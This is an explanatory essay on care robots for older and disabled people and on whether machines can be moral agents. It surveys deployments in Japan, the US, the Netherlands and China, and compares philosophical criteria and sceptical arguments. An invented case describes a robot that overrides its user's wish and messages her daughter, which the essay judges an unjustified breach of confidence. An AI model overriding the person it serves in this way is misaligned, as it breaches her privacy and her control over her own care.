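# Moral agency of machines and whether care robots should make choices for vulnerable people

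## Care robots and the decisions they could take over

A care robot is a machine that helps provide physical or social care. The term covers a talking device that reminds someone to take a tablet, a powered aid that helps staff move a person from bed to chair, and a humanoid assistant that might one day do both. Most people who receive such care are old, ill or disabled, and many have dementia.

Engineers have worked on such machines since the 1980s. In *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare*, Khaksar, Saplacan and colleagues (2023) reviewed 20 research projects from 2008 to 2021, most of them European. One of the earliest, the 10.7-million-euro CompanionAble project, used a metre-high mobile robot named Hector that gave reminders, monitored the house and carried video calls. The projects focused on the robots' capabilities and commercial prospects, and gave only limited attention to ethics.

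The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* (2020) sorts care robots by function. Assistive robots help with a task such as lifting or eating, monitoring robots track a person's actions or bodily functions, and companion robots talk or respond to touch. Many newer robots combine these functions.

Governments support the technology largely because they expect to run short of staff. Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in 2022 and will need about 2.72 million by 2040, according to the health ministry's *Trends in Care Technology Policy* (2026).

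### What is in use and what is on trial

Japan has subsidised care robots for more than a decade, yet its care homes have mostly installed sensors. Actu Alt Plus, in *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026), reported on a national survey of 8,955 providers taken in October 2025. Among residential facilities, 66.7 per cent used a bed sensor every day and 9.1 per cent used a robotic aid for transferring residents. Money does not explain the gap, since the subsidy for a transfer or bathing robot goes up to 1 million yen, compared with the usual ceiling of 300,000. Robots that converse with residents had reached 1.0 per cent across all types of service. Fukuoka Prefecture's survey on care robots and ICT in autumn 2025 found that 18.6 per cent of the 1,386 providers that answered had care robots and 58.2 per cent had none. Only about one provider in six replied, and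 the true share with robots is lower if those providers were more likely to answer.

Bed sensors are relevant here because staff act on their signals, although a strict definition of robots would exclude them. Magyar Hírlap, citing Reuters, reported in *Az AI által fejlesztett robotok kulcsfontosságúak lehetnek* (2025) that sensors under the mattress track how residents sleep and so reduce how often staff need to intervene at night. Public policy has begun to build on this reduction. Since a revision of care fees in fiscal 2024, Japan has paid a supplement to providers that install monitoring devices and keep improving their working methods, and it allows some technologically advanced homes looser staffing ratios. The health ministry (MHLW) plans to study the change, and its outline of a research project on productivity in care work lists residents' safety among the effects still to check.

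In the United States the best-known product is ElliQ, a voice-operated companion that looks like a small table lamp with a head that swivels and lights up. It starts conversations, checks in daily and reminds people about medicines and appointments. In March 2026 its maker, Intuition Robotics, announced that Washington State would cover it under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ* (Fierce Healthcare) reports that the state set no cap on the number of eligible recipients. They must belong to one of two long-term care programmes and receive services in their own home, and they may choose the device as part of their care plan, according to the company's *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026). Wisconsin, Florida and New York supply it to selected groups,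 according to *As America's population ages, states are looking to AI* (Pluribus News).

There is little evidence of benefit so far. The company cites a pilot in two Washington counties in which 95 per cent of participants reported reduced loneliness, but it does not give the number of participants or a comparison group. In the same announcement, only 43 per cent said they felt safer, less lonely and less anxious. In October 2026 the University of Texas Medical Branch was recruiting older adults for a study of ElliQ at home (UTMB, 2026).

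Dutch care organisations have used social robots for some years, in nursing homes and in private houses. Bob Hofstede, a researcher who has watched people use them, told ICT&health that older people expect to hold whole conversations with a robot and find that they cannot. He also found that a talking assistant works better at home, while a robot shaped like a seal or a cat holds attention better in a noisy shared living room.

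China has displayed a wider variety of machines. *How large is China's companion robot market?*, published in Global Times, describes a Shenzhen nursing home that began bringing in robots in 2019, where robots lead tai chi, play chess and listen to residents' stories, and a wheeled humanoid delivers supplies and folds clothes. According to 24 Chasa's report on robots for older people, robots in the town of Wuzhen carry meals and medicines along fixed routes, and portable bathing equipment lets one carer wash a bedridden person, a job that used to take two. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in favourable coverage, but it too quotes a market analyst who considers large-scale use still at a development stage.

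General-purpose robots are still mostly in trials. The University of New Hampshire is testing Stretch 4, a wheeled robot with a telescoping gripper, in the home of Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old with dementia after a brain injury. The robot prompts him to eat, drink, wash and exercise, and his wife can now go shopping without him. The Los Angeles Times, in *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026), reported that the robot costs nearly $30,000 and judged humanoids still far from useful in most homes, partly because one that trips could injure a frail person. In Japan, the start-up donut robotics has been testing its humanoids with the care-home operator Charm Care since July 2026, according to the company's release, *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (APOC Wire, 2026). A hospital in Nagoya has tried using a humanoid to guide visitors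 and clear tables, according to Udinmwen's *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (2026). AIREC, a prototype from Waseda University, can help a person sit up or put on socks, though its lead researcher does not expect it to be ready for care homes and hospitals until around 2030.

WORLD reported in *A robot for grandma* that commercial care robots can perform only the tasks their makers programmed. This is truer of the robots' actions than of their speech. For example, ElliQ's maker has added large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so nobody scripts its conversation.

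### A ladder of decisions

A machine that can do little with its hands may still settle a good deal. Six decisions, in rising order of moral weight, make it easier to compare cases:

- how often to remind someone
- when to report a refusal to a doctor or relative
- whether to fetch something harmful
- whether to block a door
- how many hours of care to grant
- whether someone moves to a care home

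A decision carries more weight when it is harder to undo, affects more of a person's life, or goes more directly against what the person wants.

Reminders come first because a bad choice usually does little harm, though too many are a nuisance and too few can lead to a missed dose. Reporting a refusal involves other people. ElliQ's companion app already sends relatives updates and lets them see how much someone uses the device. A daughter who learns that her father has stopped taking his tablets may be grateful for the news, while he may think it is none of her business.

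Fetching can have serious consequences, depending on the object. The Stretch robot can bring a water bottle and hold it while a person drinks through a straw. A robot that can do that could also bring whisky or a second packet of painkillers. If it refused, someone who can walk to the cupboard would only be inconvenienced, but someone who cannot would have to go without.

Blocking a door goes further, since it stops a person from doing something she has already started to do. The nearest equivalents in ordinary use are small household devices. Washington's programme pays for switches that turn off an appliance after a period without motion, but not for appliance locks that keep a client from food or for video surveillance of the client. The programme's manual, Washington State DSHS's *Community First Choice (CFC)* (2025), gives no reason for these exclusions. It also excludes hearing aids,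 so the list should not be read as an ethical ruling. Still, turning off a forgotten hob usually does what its owner would want, whereas locking her fridge stops her from doing what she wants.

Granting hours of care and moving someone into a home are care-arrangement decisions, which determine what care a person gets, how much, from whom, where and on what terms. An office can make these decisions without touching or restraining anyone, but a person granted too few hours may be left waiting in a wet bed. Moving to a care home can separate a married couple or take someone away from the street where they have lived all their life, and few decisions late in life are harder to reverse. Khaksar and colleagues cite research linking nursing-home admission with distress, depression and earlier death. People who enter nursing homes are usually sicker than those who don't, so the link does not prove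 that the move causes these outcomes.

The order is only rough. A single report to a worried son can start the chain of events that ends in a care home.

### Executing, recommending and deciding

How much a machine takes over also depends on whether it carries out a human's decision, recommends a decision to a human, or makes the decision itself.

The robot in the Marquis home executes a care protocol, posted on the wall, that lists the exercises, the meal and medicine reminders and the evening routine. It prompts Brian Marquis to wash only after he has walked into the bathroom. Sensors determine when the prompts start, following a rule that people chose. The German Ethics Council points out that a self-learning system may still reach a given goal by means its developers did not foresee, even though it did not choose the goal.

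ElliQ is an example of a device that makes recommendations. It estimates how well a person manages everyday tasks and looks for changes in behaviour. When it detects a decline, it alerts clinicians that an assessment is advisable, and a clinician decides whether to carry one out.

A machine makes a decision if its output takes effect without anyone having to agree to it. Australia comes close to this in home care, where an assessment algorithm has set older people's level of support since November 2025. In such an arrangement, people have at most a human override, the power to replace the system's decision before it takes effect.

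In practice, the boundaries between carrying out, recommending and making a decision can shift. A robot that messages a relative after three missed doses is carrying out a human decision if the patient and her doctor chose that number. It is making the decision itself if it works out from her past behaviour when a refusal is serious enough to report. A robot that only makes recommendations is also, in effect, deciding if busy staff approve every one without looking.

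### Vulnerability and decision-making capacity

These roles matter more in care than in a warehouse because of the people they affect. The German Ethics Council describes people in need of care as particularly vulnerable in body, mind or emotions, and therefore in a weak position to voice their needs and enforce their claims. A customer who gets bad service can complain or go elsewhere, but a man who cannot leave his bed without a hoist depends on whoever controls it, however sharp his mind. Someone who can no longer put a complaint into words may put up with a mistake for months.

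Vulnerable people still want to be in charge. In *How concerned should we be about 'carebots'?*, the Oxford ethicist Emmer De Albuquerque Green stresses that people value choice and control over their lives, including the technology in them. She warns of a future in which somebody puts a robot into a person's home and it does not give the support that person needs.

Whether a person's choice should stand often depends on their decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information needed for a particular decision, and to communicate a choice. Capacity is specific to each decision, so a diagnosis cannot establish whether someone has it. Someone with dementia may be able to choose between a bath and a shower, or to turn down an exercise video, but be unable to compare two operations. She may understand information about her finances but forget it before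 she can weigh it. A choice that looks foolish to others does not show that she lacks capacity either, since people with good memories also make foolish choices.

Capacity can also fluctuate. Tiredness, pain, a new drug or an infection can take it away for just an afternoon. An assessment from March is therefore weak evidence of whether someone has capacity when they refuse something in June. A machine that stores "has capacity" or "lacks capacity" as a fixed entry in a profile will sometimes be wrong. As a modest, related safeguard, the programme in Washington's manual pays for a medication dispenser only if the client can take the medicine without help once the device has issued the reminder or the dose.

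### An invented case

Mrs Pryce is 84, lives alone and has early dementia. Her doctor has prescribed a week of antibiotics for a urinary infection, and on the second day she refuses them. She says the last course made her sick and she would rather drink plenty of water and wait. In the morning she can explain this clearly and knows that the infection might get worse. By evening she is confused, possibly because of the infection, and asks when her husband, who died nine years ago, will be home.

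Mrs Pryce has a care robot that reminds her to take her tablets, fetches things and can send messages to her doctor and her daughter. The daughter lives two hours away and thinks it is time for a care home. Mrs Pryce has said since long before her diagnosis that she will stay where she is. A review of her home care hours is due next month.

Some philosophers argue that machines cannot reason ethically and so cannot be moral agents, which are roughly beings that others can hold to account for right and wrong conduct. They conclude that machines should not decide how to care for people like Mrs Pryce. Is the premise true, and does the conclusion follow from it? If it does follow, does it cover every decision, from the timing of her next reminder to where she will live, or only some? And does it apply equally to a machine that carries out decisions, one that recommends them and one that makes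 them?

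## What it takes to be a moral agent

A moral agent is a being whose conduct can be right or wrong and whom others can hold accountable for it. A nurse who ignores a call bell has done something wrong, and her patient may demand an explanation from her. If a storm cuts the power to the bell, the patient is just as badly off but cannot hold the storm accountable. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma (2009) treats accountability as part of the concept of moral agency. If moral standards apply to someone, she should follow them, and others may judge her by them.

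The standard view in philosophy is that only adults with ordinary powers of reasoning are moral agents. Brey (2014) explains that only these adults can reason morally, and that people expect moral behaviour only from them. The standard view excludes small children, animals, objects and adults who cannot tell right from wrong.

### Agents, patients and defendants

People easily confuse moral agency with causing something, mattering morally, or being legally liable. Causal agency is the power to bring something about. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong because they owe it consideration for its own sake. Legal liability means that a court can punish someone or order them to pay, and lawmakers may impose it on people who did nothing wrong. In many countries, for example, a manufacturer must compensate the victims of a defective product even if it took every reasonable care.

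| | Causes effects | Moral agent (standard view) | Moral patient | Legally liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Guide dog | Yes | No | Yes | No, but its owner may be |
| Small child | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Rarely |
| Company | Yes, through its staff | No, though some disagree | No, though its staff are | Yes |
| Care robot | Yes | No | Probably not | No, but its maker or operator may be |

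A faulty thermostat can kill a frail man in winter, but throwing it away does not wrong it. Kicking a guide dog does wrong the dog, although the dog is not to blame if it leads its owner into traffic. Courts fine companies, but a company cannot be hurt. Hakli and Mäkelä report in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that, on the standard view, groups of people are not morally responsible agents, and neither are animals or robots. Legal liability therefore does not show whether something is a moral agent. A parliament could make care robots liable, say by requiring an insurance fund for each one, without changing the robots themselves.

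Whether a robot could be a moral patient is a separate question. *How Could We Know When a Robot Was a Moral Patient?* (2021) proposes regarding a machine as a moral patient to the extent that it shares cognitive mechanisms with animals that people already regard as moral patients. A device that fetches water and reminds people to take their tablets probably shares very few.

A person can also be a moral agent only some of the time while remaining a moral patient throughout. If Mrs Pryce throws a cup at her daughter in the morning, when her mind is clear, her daughter may reasonably be angry with her. If she does so in the evening, when she is confused, blaming her would be inappropriate, but her daughter still owes her just as much care.

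### What the standard view requires

Deborah Johnson, a leading defender of the standard view, gave it precise conditions, which Behdadi and Munthe (2020) set out in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*. To be a moral agent, a being must use its body to cause a physical event that matters morally. It must also have its own beliefs, desires and similar states that together form a reason for acting, and these states must directly cause the event.

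Suppose a nurse hides a tablet in a spoonful of jam because she wants her patient to recover and believes he will not notice. A robot could make the same movement. On Johnson's view, the robot would not be a moral agent, because it has no beliefs or desires of its own to cause the movement, and any purpose in what it does comes from its designers.

Himma, another defender of the view, adds that a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in standard cases. Some defenders also require consciousness, partly because blame seems pointless when its target cannot feel shame or remorse.

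### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, detach moral agency from minds altogether. In their account, whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to take into account. At the chosen level, an agent needs:

- interactivity: it and its surroundings act on each other
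- autonomy: it can change its own state without an outside stimulus
- adaptability: its experience can change the rules by which it changes state

Autonomy here means far less than a person's power to govern her own life, so Behdadi and Munthe prefer the word "independence". An agent with these properties is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. A hospital thermostat that tracked patients' well-being and revised its own operating criteria would qualify, but an ordinary thermostat does not, because it only responds to the temperature.

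Whether a machine counts as adaptive, and so as an agent, can depend on the level at which it is observed. Menace, a machine built from matchboxes that Donald Michie described in 1961, learns to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for possible moves. Its operator draws a bead at random to choose a move, removes beads after a loss and adds them after a win or a draw. Someone watching a single game sees no learning, but over many games Menace improves, so it counts as adaptive and as an agent. Anyone who opens the boxes and reads the instructions, however, finds a fixed procedure applied to changing numbers of beads, and at that level Menace is not adaptive.

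Floridi and Sanders call the result "mind-less morality". An agent is good if all its actions respect a certain threshold and evil if any action violates it. An agent can be a source of evil without deserving blame, and the sensible response to a bad agent is to repair, isolate or delete it. Similarly, Floridi and Sanders argue that search-and-rescue dogs do good by saving lives even though the search is a game to the dogs.

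In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argued against this conclusion with the same method, using levels of abstraction to show differences between computers and human moral agents. They argued that a designer remains responsible even when a machine has changed so much that her original intentions are no longer visible in it. This objection is strong for care robots. A family sees only how the robot behaves, while its manufacturer can inspect the code, so the same robot may be a moral agent for the family and a mechanism for the manufacturer. Floridi and Sanders can reply that some levels suit a given purpose better than others. But for finding out who must explain a missed dose, the level that includes the code and the people who wrote it is surely better.

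Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, also judges robots from the outside, but sets stricter conditions. The robot must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators. It must behave in ways that people can explain only by ascribing to it some "intention" to do good or harm. Its behaviour must also show an understanding of its responsibility to some other moral agent. It need not be a person, and its beliefs may be merely apparent.

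Sullins's example is a robot that looks after older people. In a later version of the paper, he argues that since a human nurse is a moral agent, a machine with the same duties would be one too, if it acted autonomously and with apparent intention and understood its role in the health system's responsibility towards the patient. He adds that such a machine is "not something that is currently on offer", and he warns against using lesser machines as if they were full moral agents. Yet he concludes that even the modest robots of his day were moral agents "of a sort" at some levels of abstraction.

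Sullins relies on a comparison with guide dogs. People praise the dog as well as its trainer, and he thinks some robots have more in common with the dog than with a hammer. Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, challenges the analogy. A dog has wants and feelings, which is probably part of why praising it seems natural. Sullins also concedes that no robot is as cognitively robust as a guide dog.

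His tests also depend on what observers feel compelled to assume, and he notes that people easily anthropomorphise robots. A lonely man whose device asks him every morning how he slept may feel compelled to assume that it is concerned about him, even though the programmer who scheduled the question would not.

### Functional and full moral agents

It may help to give up the idea of a single threshold. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), distinguishes:

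- **Ethical-impact agents**, whose actions have good or bad effects whether or not anyone intended them. Even a digital watch counts if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- **Implicit ethical agents**, which have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine has to pay out the right amount, and a warning device alerts a pilot who is too near the ground.
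- **Explicit ethical agents**, which identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict.
- **Full ethical agents**, which also have consciousness, free will and intentionality, meaning mental states that are about something. Normal adults are the main example.

Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, doubts that the watch and the cash machine are agents, because their moral qualities come entirely from the people who use or design them. The dispute about care robots mostly concerns explicit agents. Misselhorn points out that even deciding when to remind a person or message her relatives means weighing her autonomy, privacy and health, and her relatives' worries, against one another. A dispenser that beeps at eight o'clock does no such weighing, although its designer may have done some.

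Moor would test a robot's competence at ethical decisions by asking it to justify them. Comparing its decisions with people's would be a weaker test, because people disagree about ethics. In 2009 he regarded a sophisticated explicit ethical robot as futuristic. Language models now produce moral justifications within seconds, so his test has become easier to pass. It has also become less informative, because a persuasive justification may not describe how the system reached its decision.

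Misselhorn calls a machine a functional moral agent if it processes morally relevant information and selects its actions by moral criteria. It need not be conscious or responsible. A full moral agent can also reflect on its reasons, justify them and bear responsibility. *Machine Ethics in Care* (Misselhorn, 2024) compares a functional moral agent to a chess program. The program represents the position of the pieces, identifies the permitted moves and picks the most promising one. A functional moral agent likewise represents its options and chooses among them on moral grounds. The chess program's programmers do not prescribe each move, and they could not, because it plays far better than they do. Misselhorn considers this one reason to call the program an agent in its own right.

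She also says that such an agent follows the norms it has but does not reflect on them or challenge them, and that it has no free will and bears no responsibility. Even its standing as a moral agent depends on people. When ChatGPT writes "apples are healthy", the words have meaning only because people already use them that way. Similarly, a robot's choice counts as a moral one only in the context of human moral practice.

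The comparison with chess works better for agency than for morality. The rules of chess define winning, so anyone can check whether a program plays well. No such rules determine how much a daughter's worry should count against her mother's privacy. If programmers set the balance, or the system learns it from human judgements, people have already made part of the moral judgement. Moor also uses chess to argue that a machine needs neither consciousness nor free will to make good ethical decisions. His argument succeeds if all that matters is which option the machine picks, but not if acting well also means acting for the right reasons.

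### The same robot under each criterion

Suppose that Mrs Pryce's robot has learned from months of her behaviour which of her refusals tend to be serious. On the second morning of her antibiotics, she refuses the tablet, explains why, and asks the robot to tell her doctor but not her daughter. The robot weighs her request against the risk from the infection and messages them both. Her daughter rings a care home that afternoon. Telling the doctor would have been enough, so messaging her daughter was an unjustified breach of confidence. Did the robot do wrong?

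On the standard view, the robot did nothing morally wrong, because it is not capable of moral wrongdoing. Something still went badly, and Mrs Pryce should take her complaint to the people who built the robot or set it up.

For Floridi and Sanders, the robot is a moral agent at the level at which the family observes it, because it responds to Mrs Pryce, acts without a prompt, learns, and has caused a harm. As the source of that harm, it should be corrected but not blamed.

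The answer is less certain under Sullins's criteria. The robot acted without anyone directing it, and the daughter would naturally say that it was trying to protect her mother. But its engineers could explain the message without supposing that the robot believed it had a duty to anyone. If so, it falls short of the robotic caregiver Sullins describes.

The robot is an explicit ethical agent in Moor's scheme because it weighed one consideration against another. If it had only followed a rule to message both people after any refusal, it would have been an implicit one, even though Mrs Pryce would have seen the same two messages. Moor's classification depends on what happens inside the machine, whereas Sullins looks at how its behaviour appears to others. Misselhorn would call the robot a functional moral agent that bears no responsibility.

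The philosophers disagree much more about whether to call the robot a moral agent than about whether to blame it. Johnson, Floridi and Sanders, and Misselhorn would not blame the robot, and Sullins holds that existing machines lack the full moral agency that would justify blame. Part of the confusion comes from the word "accountable", which Floridi and Sanders apply to anything that is the source of a good or evil action. In ordinary use, someone who is accountable owes others an explanation and may deserve their criticism. Anyone who relies on Floridi and Sanders to show that robots are moral agents, and then concludes that a robot can answer to Mrs Pryce for what it did, is confusing these two meanings.

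The robot is therefore not a moral agent in the ordinary sense. It may still weigh privacy well, but doing so would not give it the right to decide. Moor notes that even if a robot were competent to choose someone's next meal, that person would still be justified in wanting to choose it herself.

### Asking which practices machines should join

Behdadi and Munthe think the whole debate is misguided because its participants use different and often unexplained concepts of moral agency, so much of their disagreement may be only apparent. They would ask how far machines should take part in practices where people normally assume moral agency, such as sharing responsibility for a task, rather than what conditions a moral agent must meet. The answer would depend on the value of the machine's work, the harm it could do and the wider effects of including it. People already make such decisions about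 children, trusting them with more responsibility as they grow up.

This suits care quite well, because care consists of many practices and a machine need not take part in all of them. A care home might let a robot keep the medication record but refuse to accept its apology in place of the manager's.

Behdadi and Munthe also suggest erring on the side of inclusion, since excluding a real moral agent would be worse than treating something as one by mistake. In care, though, mistaken inclusion can also harm patients. If managers hold the robot responsible for a missed dose, the patient may have nobody to complain to. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where no human seems fairly to blame for a harm, and managers could create one just by blaming the machine.

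A more basic objection is that admission to a practice needs criteria of its own. Behdadi and Munthe raise this as a "demarcation problem". A criterion strict enough to keep machines out may also exclude some people who belong, and loosening it to include all those people may let in machines that do not belong. They leave open how serious the problem is, but it is hard to avoid in care. Suppose that taking part in promising required the ability to recall yesterday's promise and explain why one broke it. A chatbot with a stored log might pass, and Mrs Pryce would fail on some evenings. Hardly anyone would conclude that the chatbot had the better claim to be included.

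The proposal can still work if its criteria vary with the practice. Keeping a medication record requires accuracy, which a care home can test without a theory of moral agency. Criteria for blame are harder to set, because it makes little sense to blame something that cannot understand the complaint or see it as a reason to act differently. Behdadi and Munthe hoped to set aside the question of what robots can understand, but anyone deciding whether to include robots in the practice of blame will have to ask it.

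## The argument that machines cannot reason about what to do

Practical reasoning means working out what to do based on reasons, and acting on the result. When Mrs Pryce refuses her antibiotic, a nurse weighs the infection against the earlier sickness, considers whether Mrs Pryce understands the risk, and then either puts the tablet away or tries again. Several philosophers hold that no machine can do this, however sensible its behaviour looks, and they offer three independent arguments. Some think that reasoning requires a kind of life that machines do not have. Others argue that machines can only follow rules, or that a machine could do the right thing every time without ever doing it for the right reasons.

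### Reasoning as the product of a life

*Intelligent machines, care work and the nature of practical reasoning* (Robson, 2019) starts from the work of the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre explained the virtues partly through "practices", cooperative activities such as medicine or chess that have rewards a person can gain only by doing them well. He also drew on the narrative unity of a life, the idea that a person's choices make sense as episodes in a continuing story and that other people can ask her to account for how they fit together. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), he stressed that everyone starts out helpless. Children learn to reason from adults who look after them and teach them to ask whether the things they want are good to have. Later they look after others in turn.

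MacIntyre's ideas suit paid care work reasonably well. In a doctoral thesis on MacIntyre and work, Sinnicks argues that productive activities can count as practices, and that modern working life fits the theory better than MacIntyre realised.

Robson's argument, which is conceptual and uses no empirical data, runs as follows:

- Certain social experiences are essential for moral development, including giving and receiving care and living a life with narrative unity.
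- Machines, however advanced, cannot take part in these experiences in key respects.
- Machines therefore cannot develop as practical reasoners.
- It follows that they cannot be moral agents and cannot care.

Robson concludes that, it seems, care robots do not exist. This is partly a claim about terminology, since machines that lift people out of bed exist whatever they are called. He does not want to get rid of such machines. He wants care practitioners to take more of a lead in developing assistive technology, because he worries about the power of technology companies and the bodies that commission care.

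The obvious objection is that how someone acquired an ability does not determine whether she has it. A man who learned Welsh entirely from recordings still speaks Welsh. Human children may well need years of care before they can reason about what to do, but a machine might acquire the same ability in another way, just as a pocket calculator does arithmetic without learning it as children do.

A follower of MacIntyre can reply that practical reasoning is unlike arithmetic because the reasoner's history is part of the ability to do it. Reasoning about what to do means asking what it would be good for *me* to do, given what I have promised and who depends on me. Something that has promised nothing and has nothing to lose cannot ask that question, although it may calculate an answer to another person's question.

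This reply saves the argument but limits what it can show about care, where the question is usually what would be good for someone else. A nurse deciding whether to offer the tablet again needs to know what would be good for Mrs Pryce, and the nurse's own life story helps only by helping her understand Mrs Pryce's. If a machine could answer that question well by other means, Robson would have shown that it is not a practical reasoner in MacIntyre's sense, but not that it chooses badly.

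The words "however advanced" are also hard to defend. A future robot might spend ten years in one household, remember all of it and depend on the family for repairs. Robson would presumably call this maintenance rather than care, and he would be right if the robot has no well-being of its own. Whether a machine could have well-being depends largely on consciousness and feeling, which raise separate arguments. Stokes and Palmer (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Nursing*, argue more cautiously that AI cannot for now care in the sense central to nursing, though it may support nurses. They use the ethics of caring to divide tasks between the two. A hospital could accept that division without deciding whether future machines could care.

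### Whose dilemma it is

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Robson's account of moral development. He argues that the project of building ethics into machines rests on a flawed understanding of ethics. Following the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, he holds that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person, and that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. This argument does not depend on how anyone learned to reason, so the example of the Welsh speaker does not count against it.

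Mrs Pryce's daughter, for example, thinks it is time for her mother to move into a care home. Her brother, a social worker and a chatbot may all give her sound advice, but she still has to decide what she will press her mother to do. Simply following the cleverest adviser would avoid the problem rather than solve it. It also matters who gives the advice, since "You are allowed to stop" means much more from a friend who nursed his own wife through dementia than from a chatbot, even if the chatbot is right.

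Many care decisions, however, are less personal than the daughter's. A patient usually knows nothing about the night nurse's life, and whether she should wake the doctor depends on the patient's temperature and breathing. Hospitals could hardly have policies if every decision were personal in the way the daughter's is. Sparrow could answer that the nurse must still be able to stand behind what she did. He could also accept that most decisions are not dilemmas. His argument would then be weak against a machine that schedules reminders, but much stronger against one that decides where somebody lives.

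His view also has a consequence for people. Whether to risk the infection is first of all Mrs Pryce's problem. If dilemmas belong to particular people, her doctor and her daughter need a justification for making this decision for her, just as a robot would.

Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, points out that it is not always clear whether Sparrow and other sceptics deny only that machines can be full moral agents, or also that they can be functional ones in Misselhorn's sense. Having a dilemma of one's own seems necessary for full moral agency, but a system that sorts refusals into those worth reporting and those best left alone does not need one. To rule out functional moral agents as well, a sceptic has to show that machines will choose badly, which the argument about rules tries to do.

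### Whether moral judgement fits into rules

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, put this argument forward in a debate about autonomous weapons. In outline:

- No list of rules can capture good moral judgement.
- Machines can only follow rules.
- Machines therefore cannot reproduce good moral judgement.

Philosophers find it plausible that no list of rules is enough to decide what to do, and the example of refused medicine shows why. The rule "If the patient refuses, do not give it" needs an exception for patients who lack decision-making capacity. That exception needs another for people who refused in advance, while they still had capacity. The rule must also cover a patient who pushes the cup away but opens her mouth for the spoon. Adding "unless the harm would be serious" does not remove the difficulty, because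 deciding which harms are serious takes judgement, and so would applying a further rule about seriousness.

Aristotle thought that deciding what to do takes practical wisdom, the developed ability to see what a particular situation requires. Groff and Symons (2023) use his wise person, the *phronimos*, as their standard for machines, rather than treating ethics as a set of laws. They ask whether a machine could, in principle, make wise judgements as Aristotle understood them.

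The argument's weak point is its claim that machines can only follow rules. That claim fit many older systems. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 49 papers describing 48 machines with some ethics built in or designed for them. It used an existing distinction between top-down systems, which apply a theory or set of principles, bottom-up systems, which learn from data, and hybrids of the two. Identifying a system's ethical theory proved difficult, and two philosophers and a computer scientist still disagreed on four of the papers after several rounds of classification.

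Large language models are even less like a rulebook. In training, software adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output matches human text and then scores well against people's preferences or other measures of quality. Developers may also give the model written principles, but nobody writes out what to do when an old woman says "I don't want to be a bother" and leaves her pill on the saucer. A good model can still suggest that she may be accepting discomfort out of politeness and recommend asking her again in a different way.

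The argument depends on using "rules" in two senses. The claim that no list of rules captures moral judgement is about rules stated in words such as "harm" and "consent", which one person could write down and another could apply. The claim that machines only follow rules is true of learned models only if "rules" means the instructions for multiplying and adding that make up every step of their operation.

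A defender could repair the argument by claiming that no computation of any kind could match good judgement, but the failure of written rulebooks gives little support to that claim. Machines recognise faces even though nobody has managed to write down rules for recognising a friend's face.

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, defends a claim this strong about machines that infer their moral principles from the bottom up. He relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever finish. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could use it to write a contrary program, which takes the code of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would finish when given its own code. If it would finish, the contrary program loops forever, and if it would not, the contrary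 program stops. Given its own code, the contrary program would therefore finish if and only if it did not finish, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

Passamonti recasts moral problems as "algorithmic moral questions" and argues that the halting problem puts moral reasoning beyond these machines. The mathematics is sound but does not support a conclusion this strong. Turing's theorem shows that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. An engineer can still build a particular program that always finishes, for example by having it take the best option it has found after two seconds. Such a robot might miss a better option, but a nurse with six other patients might miss it too. Unless people can solve the halting problem, which nobody has shown, the theorem does not separate their moral reasoning from a machine's.

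Purves and colleagues have a better reply, because they say what judgement requires beyond rules. They mention adjusting principles and verdicts about cases until the two fit together, perceiving a fact as a moral consideration, moral imagination, and moral experience with a felt character. They believe machines cannot have these abilities even in principle. This looks doubtful for the first ability, since a language model will at least produce a fair imitation of it on request. Felt experience belongs with the arguments about consciousness.

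Graff examines moral sensitivity, the ability to perceive what matters, as a skill that plausibly underlies the capacity to reliably do the right thing. In a care home, much of the moral work consists of noticing things before anyone deliberates. For example, a carer notices that a resident has stopped wearing her hearing aid since her new neighbour arrived, and wonders whether somebody is shouting at her. If a robot logs this as a drop in device use, deliberating afterwards will not correct the mistake.

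Whether learned models have enough of this skill has to be tested. There is some reason to expect trouble, because models learn from recorded cases, and if the exceptions to moral rules are endless, there will always be cases unlike the recorded ones. But people also learn from examples, as Aristotle emphasised. The fact that ethics cannot be codified is therefore a good reason to distrust a robot that runs on a short list of rules, but it does not show that every machine must judge badly.

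### Doing the right thing for the right reasons

Suppose that a robot did always choose correctly. Purves and colleagues argue that something would still be missing:

- A decision can have the right result and still be morally deficient, because whoever made it did not act for the right reasons.
- Acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, or else the ability to take a fact as counting in favour of an action.
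- Machines have neither.
- A machine's moral decisions are therefore deficient in at least one respect, even if they match a human being's decisions or improve on them.

Two carers might each sit up all night with a dying man, one because the man is frightened and the other because she hopes he will leave her something in his will. He gets the same company from both, yet most people would think less of what the second carer did.

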